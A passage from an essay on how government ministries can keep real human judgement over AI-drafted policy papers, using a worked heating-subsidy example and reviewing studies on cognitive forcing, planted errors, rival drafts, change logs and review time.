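The first stage would split the drafting of the heating paper into parts. Estimating what insulation saves is a prediction, so a well-tested model could help with it. Weighing speed against total savings takes discretion, so Green would leave that mainly or entirely to people. This division is sensible, and it would put responsibility on the ministry head who bought the tool instead of the official with 40 minutes. It would also require someone to find out, before the first real paper reaches a minister, whether officials notice planted errors.

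The proposal fits language models less well than risk scores, though. A county buys a risk score for one purpose, so there is an obvious time to review it. A ministry gets a language model as part of its office software and may use it for thousands of purposes, only some of them involving advice to ministers. One Australian official whom Hart and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT on a personal iPad, where no approval process would have detected it.

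Green also wants access to an algorithm's source code, training data and development process before he would call it trustworthy. The companies behind the leading commercial language models don't publish all of this, so a strict reading would rule out most of those models for important decisions. A government unwilling to go that far would have to settle for testing the outputs.

Such tests go out of date. If a review takes six months and the vendor replaces the model every four, the ministry will always be using a version that nobody has approved. The ministry could run a short standard test on each new version, but officials' habits may change too, as the Kentucky judges' did.

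Green accepts that what counts as an improvement depends on the context, and gives accuracy and fairness as common standards. Neither is enough to determine whether AI-drafted papers help ministers choose better between a rebate and a grant. A ministry can test how many wrong figures its officials catch and how many feasible options its drafts omit, which would be more than any of the rules above require.

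Public approval may also be a formality. Green acknowledges that involving the public properly remains an open challenge. A councillor who receives a 200-page justification on the day of the vote has little time to examine it, like the minister who receives a paper at half past four.

### What such a rule can and cannot guarantee

A well-drafted human-in-the-loop rule, properly enforced, can guarantee:

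- A named person. Somebody with legal authority makes the decision, and parliament, the courts and the press know whom to question.
- A power to refuse. The minister may reject every option or ask for another, although a short deadline can make this power costly to use.
- A record. The rule can require the ministry to keep the prompts, the drafts and the name of whoever approved them, so that others can reconstruct what happened.

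It cannot guarantee:

- Attention. A rule can set aside an hour for review, but it can't make the reviewer look for the error in that hour.
- Understanding. Training and explanations may help, but someone can complete a course, read every page and still not know that the £350 came from 40 detached houses.
- A fair option list. The minister's right to choose among three options doesn't tell her that a fourth was feasible, or who left it out.

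## Working methods that keep judgement with the official

A rule can require an official to see a draft, but whether she examines it depends largely on how the ministry organises the work. Researchers have tested some working methods that might help, mostly on people who weren't officials.

### Priorities and a first view

Before the minister sees the draft, she could take ten minutes to write down her priorities and the option she favours. Her note might read: "Help the poorest households this winter. After that, save households as much as possible. I'm leaning towards a grant." If the draft then compares the options only by benefit per pound, her private office can see that it leaves out her first priority. The ministry can also use the note later to see how far her view changed after she read the draft.

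Officials can do the same with facts. An economist who writes down, before reading the AI draft, that insulation probably saves £150 to £250 a year has a reason to question a figure of £350 in it.

Experimenters have asked lay people and radiologists to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but apparently nobody has tested a written list of priorities, with officials or anyone else. People who answer first follow fewer wrong recommendations, though some cling to their own answer, as the radiologists did. A minister who has written that she is "leaning towards a grant" may defend the grant against good evidence. If she has time to write down only one thing, it should be her priorities.

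### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before language models, including checklists and a requirement to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Each person tried two of several set-ups. One had no AI, and others showed the AI's suggestion and reasons immediately. Three added a forcing step that made people answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

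| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without any AI still did much better. Over all meals, forcing made almost no difference, so it must have lowered the share of right answers when the AI was right, by about five percentage points on a rough calculation from these averages. The three steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first answer over imposing a short wait.

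*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports Buçinca saying that participants disliked the forcing steps, but the published ratings are milder. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They were only slightly less keen to use the system often, and that difference wasn't significant. People who liked their set-up more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a ministry shouldn't choose its review steps by asking staff which ones they like.

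Forcing seems to help some people more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes earlier findings that it most helps people with a high "need for cognition", who like to think hard even when they don't have to. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people low in this trait. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may even have worsened automation bias. It also mentions alert fatigue, when doctors see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

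*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to reviewing an options paper. In it, 214 online participants reviewed AI-written texts, including an essay on a policy issue and a rewritten set of city council minutes, alongside the plan the AI had followed for each. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the text. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to pick a step and state what the AI had assumed in it. Another group considered what would happen if the most critical step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

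The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental effort, though participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two may be ineffective or even harmful. For the heating paper, a single question such as "What assumptions about the homes is the £350 based on?" would lead an official to the 40 detached houses. If the form had ten questions, he might answer them all with a perfunctory "n/a".

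### Options without a ranking

A ministry can add one line to the prompt telling the model not to rank its options. The minister then has no recommended option to fall back on when she has found fault with the others. But in the house-price experiment, hiding the recommendation had little effect by itself, and people who didn't see one rejected more correct answers. The participants were lay people, and officials apparently haven't been tested in a similar way. As with forcing, giving reasons without a recommendation seems to help people high in need for cognition most.

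An unranked list can still favour one option. To prevent this, the official could shuffle the options, keep them the same length and have the draft state which priority would make each one best. Option B, for example, would be described as "best if help for the poorest this winter matters most". Each change takes minutes, but there is not yet much evidence that any of them works.

### Rival drafts

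A second draft is most useful for finding missing options. Its drafter should know the minister's priorities and budget but shouldn't see the first list, because someone who has just read it will probably propose variations on it. A different model may notice different things in the same documents. People can add what the documents don't contain, such as how many boilers local firms could install by January.

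Rival AI drafts of a policy paper give the minister more to read. If both drafts run to 20 pages, the minister may read neither, so the second drafter could submit only the options that the first draft lacks, at half a page each. No one appears to have run a trial of rival AI drafts.

Governments faced the problem of one-sided advice long before AI. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that American presidents should hear competing options from advisers who actually favoured them. He set three conditions:

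- The advocates have roughly comparable influence, competence, information, analytical support and bargaining skill.
- The president or someone close to him takes part, to keep the debate fair.
- There is enough time for real debate.

George also wanted a neutral "custodian" of the process, who would strengthen the weaker side or find an advocate for an option that nobody was defending. In a ministry, the private office could do this job.

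AI makes the first condition harder to meet if only some advocates have it. Suppose the insulation team can produce 40 polished pages overnight, while the one official who favours boiler loans has written two pages by himself. The loans will look weaker whatever their merits, unless the private office gives both sides the same tools and page limit. A paper that arrives at half past four doesn't meet the third condition, even if many advocates contributed to it.

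George argued from cases in American foreign policy, where people were making real decisions under pressure. Without a comparison group, though, nobody can tell how much the advocacy improved those decisions.

Easier drafting could also make rival papers less informative. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, makes this argument about public comments on regulations. A detailed comment used to take a lot of effort to write, so it suggested that the sender had something at stake and probably knew something. Now that anyone can generate one, agencies may discount them all. A minister with six fluent option lists on her desk might do the same. Each list should therefore come with a person who can answer questions about it.

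### Planted errors

A ministry can plant errors in a paper to test whether its reviewers catch them. It could copy a finished paper, change £200 to £350, delete the boiler loans and give the altered version to the officials who normally clear drafts. Someone outside the team would keep a list of the changes and make sure none reached a minister. Under Green's institutional oversight, the ministry would need evidence of this kind before the tool's first real use.

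Small tests give only rough estimates. If reviewers catch six of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 26% to 88%. If they catch 30 of 50, it runs from about 45% to 74%. The ministry should therefore pool results across a team and avoid grading individuals.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss in normal work. If the same reviewers, with a catch rate of 60%, also found 12 genuine errors, the drafts probably contained about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6), and the reviewers missed about eight. This assumes that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the genuine ones.

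Occasional planted errors might also improve attention, because according to the attention account, people stop checking when checking turns up nothing. Researchers have often used planted errors to measure how well people, including doctors and business managers, review work, but apparently nobody has tested whether planting them regularly makes officials better at reviewing policy papers. It could also make officials resentful, particularly if their superiors used the results in promotion decisions.

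### What the label changes

In January 2026, a team led by Emma Wiles ran an experiment on how to describe a draft's author. They gave managers in finance and human resources documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review up to five of them. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one group read that an unnamed AI tool had produced the documents, another that the author was a human team member called Alex, and the rest that it was an AI team member called Alex-3. Across 813 usable responses, these descriptions made no significant difference.

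Marking a draft as AI-written may therefore do little on its own to improve review. Review quality was modest in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026). The AI-tool group's average F1 score was 0.48 out of 1, so managers missed many errors, flagged things that weren't wrong, or both.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Among them, those who read about Alex-3 scored 16% lower than those who read about an AI tool, and more often asked for someone else to review the work. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the drop as 18% fewer errors found in a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning that it applied to a subgroup. About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at such firms. If the share was similar in the experiment,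 the subgroup had around 190 people, or about 60 per label, so the finding needs repeating.

The registered plan *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) excluded the public sector. Still, a ministry loses nothing by calling its model a tool and printing the name of the official who answers for the draft. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that people read a ChatGPT email draft before sending it because their own name is at the bottom.

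### Time budgets and change logs

A time budget sets a minimum review time for each paper, say two hours for the official who clears it and 30 minutes for the minister. The private office sends back any paper that arrives too late to be reviewed for that long. The budget also limits how many papers the ministry can approve. An official with six hours a day for review can clear at most three a day, even if colleagues use a model to write 12.

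No trial seems to have established how long a policy paper needs, or whether officials catch more errors when they have a guaranteed minimum.

A change log would show some of what readers did with the time by recording what each one changed and why, for instance, "Saving cut from £350 to £200, because the £350 trial covered only detached houses." A reader who changes nothing should record which sources he opened. The logged reasons often make it possible to tell good corrections from bad ones, which an override rate can't do. The log also means a parliamentary committee doesn't have to rely on an official's memory.

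It is less certain that keeping a log makes people more careful. Accountability improved the students' performance in Skitka's experiments but not the pilots', and logs seem to be untested with officials. Logs also take time to keep, and officials who expect to see them in a newspaper may write as little as possible. Others may ask the model to fill in the log, in which case it won't show what a person examined.

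### Published guidance

Advice for policymakers covers some of the same ground. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, set out five principles:

- Control: officials decide what to use the model for and remain able to work without it.
- Rigour: they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources.
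- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
- Fairness: at each stage, officials ask who or what the model has left out, and look for it elsewhere.
- Transparency: they disclose how they used the model, in more detail the more it contributed to the substance.

The principles are based on published research and expert input from a Stellenbosch University webinar. Fourie and colleagues do not report testing whether officials who follow the principles make better decisions. Following their own transparency principle, they disclose that a language model helped gather and combine the material and wrote the first draft of their summary table.

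The five principles work well as a checklist of risks. An official applying the rigour principle would trace the £350 to the trial behind it, and one applying the fairness principle might find the boiler loans. But the principles don't set how many sources an official should open or how much time he should get to do it, and they don't specifically address weights such as the discount rate, so a ministry could adopt all five without changing how its officials work.

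### The heating paper, step by step

A ministry could combine several of these methods for the £400m heating decision. The times are guesses.

| Step | Who does it | Time | Failure it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State priorities before reading | Minister | 10 minutes | The draft's criteria replace hers |
| Propose a missing option | Second drafter who hasn't seen the list | 4 hours | The list omits a feasible option |
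| Rebuild one option by hand | Economist | 3 hours | A wrong figure goes unchecked |
| Show the discount rate and where the order changes | Official who clears the draft | 30 minutes | A value judgement looks technical |
| Log changes and reasons | Everyone who edits or decides | 10 minutes | Nobody can later tell review from rubber-stamping |

The minister writes that the poorest households come first. The second drafter proposes lending 160,000 households £2,500 each for new boilers. That would also use the whole £400m this year, but if borrowers repay 90% of it, the final cost is £40m, ignoring interest.

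The economist rebuilds option C. The arithmetic is right, so she opens the source and finds the 40 detached houses. She also finds the ministry's own trial, which put the saving at £200. With that figure and a 3.5% discount rate, the insulation returns 71p for each £1 spent instead of £1.24. Doing the work herself makes her look more closely, as it did for the pilots who drew their own routes.

The official who clears the draft adds a line under the table: "At £350 a year, C is the best value for money if the discount rate is below about 6%, but at £200 it isn't the best at any positive rate." The minister can see that the choice of rate matters only if she believes the £350 figure.

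She picks the grant, which she was leaning towards before she read anything. The steps were still useful because they could have changed the outcome. A minister who cared most about total savings would have chosen insulation from the original draft, but would now seriously consider the loans.

If staff always rebuild the option that looks best, they will never catch an error that makes a good option look bad, so they should sometimes pick one at random. Because Ghosh and colleagues found that a second question may add nothing, the table assigns most steps to different people. Nobody has tested the sequence as a whole.

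### The time it costs

Officials adopted AI to save time, and these steps take about one working day. If the model cut the drafting from ten days to two, the ministry would still save seven days. If officials used the model only to tidy the wording, the steps could take more time than the model saved.

Whether the procedure is worthwhile depends more on the size of the decision than on the hours it takes. If the saving is £200 a home, moving the £400m from insulation to the grant raises the benefit by about £116m. A one-in-a-thousand chance of prompting that move is worth £116,000, far more than a day of staff time. For a £400,000 scheme with the same proportions, the same chance is worth £116, less than the day costs. Ministries should reserve the full procedure for large or hard-to-reverse decisions and perhaps ask only the question about assumptions for the rest.

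Procedures can also be more burdensome than one would expect from their timetables. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Pairs had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs could use Microsoft's Copilot however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript.

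Pairs required to follow the procedure averaged 10.7 out of 22 for their documents, compared with 15.6 for other pairs, and 27% of them produced no document, compared with 4%. Many couldn't arrange the meeting. These pairs didn't rate the experience significantly worse than the others did, so managers who relied on a staff survey might have missed the problem.

The comparison is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon. A language model graded the documents and tended to give long ones higher scores, and adjusting for length cut the gap by about a third. The procedure also aimed to improve collaboration, and nobody measured whether it helped people catch errors. But the failed meetings are a useful warning for a ministry. Four of the five steps in the heating procedure need no meeting, and the minister can write her priorities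 days before the draft exists.

### Checks for show

An agency that doesn't want to find errors can still complete every step. Broughel argues that if officials' incentives stay the same, AI will make their justifications look better without improving their decisions, because the reasoning an agency publishes may not be the reasoning it used. A minister set on insulation could write her stated priorities to fit it, ask for a weak alternative and have the model write a log that looks thoughtful.

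Nick Caputo, whose essay Broughel was answering, accepts that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks legislators, courts and the public could use AI themselves to examine what agencies do. They would need access to the records, which the humanities grantees had to sue to get.

A private office can lock a dated note of the minister's priorities before the draft arrives, although she may already have made up her mind. Planting errors in the draft is a check that is harder to fake, because it is clear whether reviewers found them. If an audit office published the share of planted errors each ministry caught, the head of a ministry with a low share would have a reason to give reviewers more time. The audit office would have to choose the errors itself, since a ministry could make its own easy to find.
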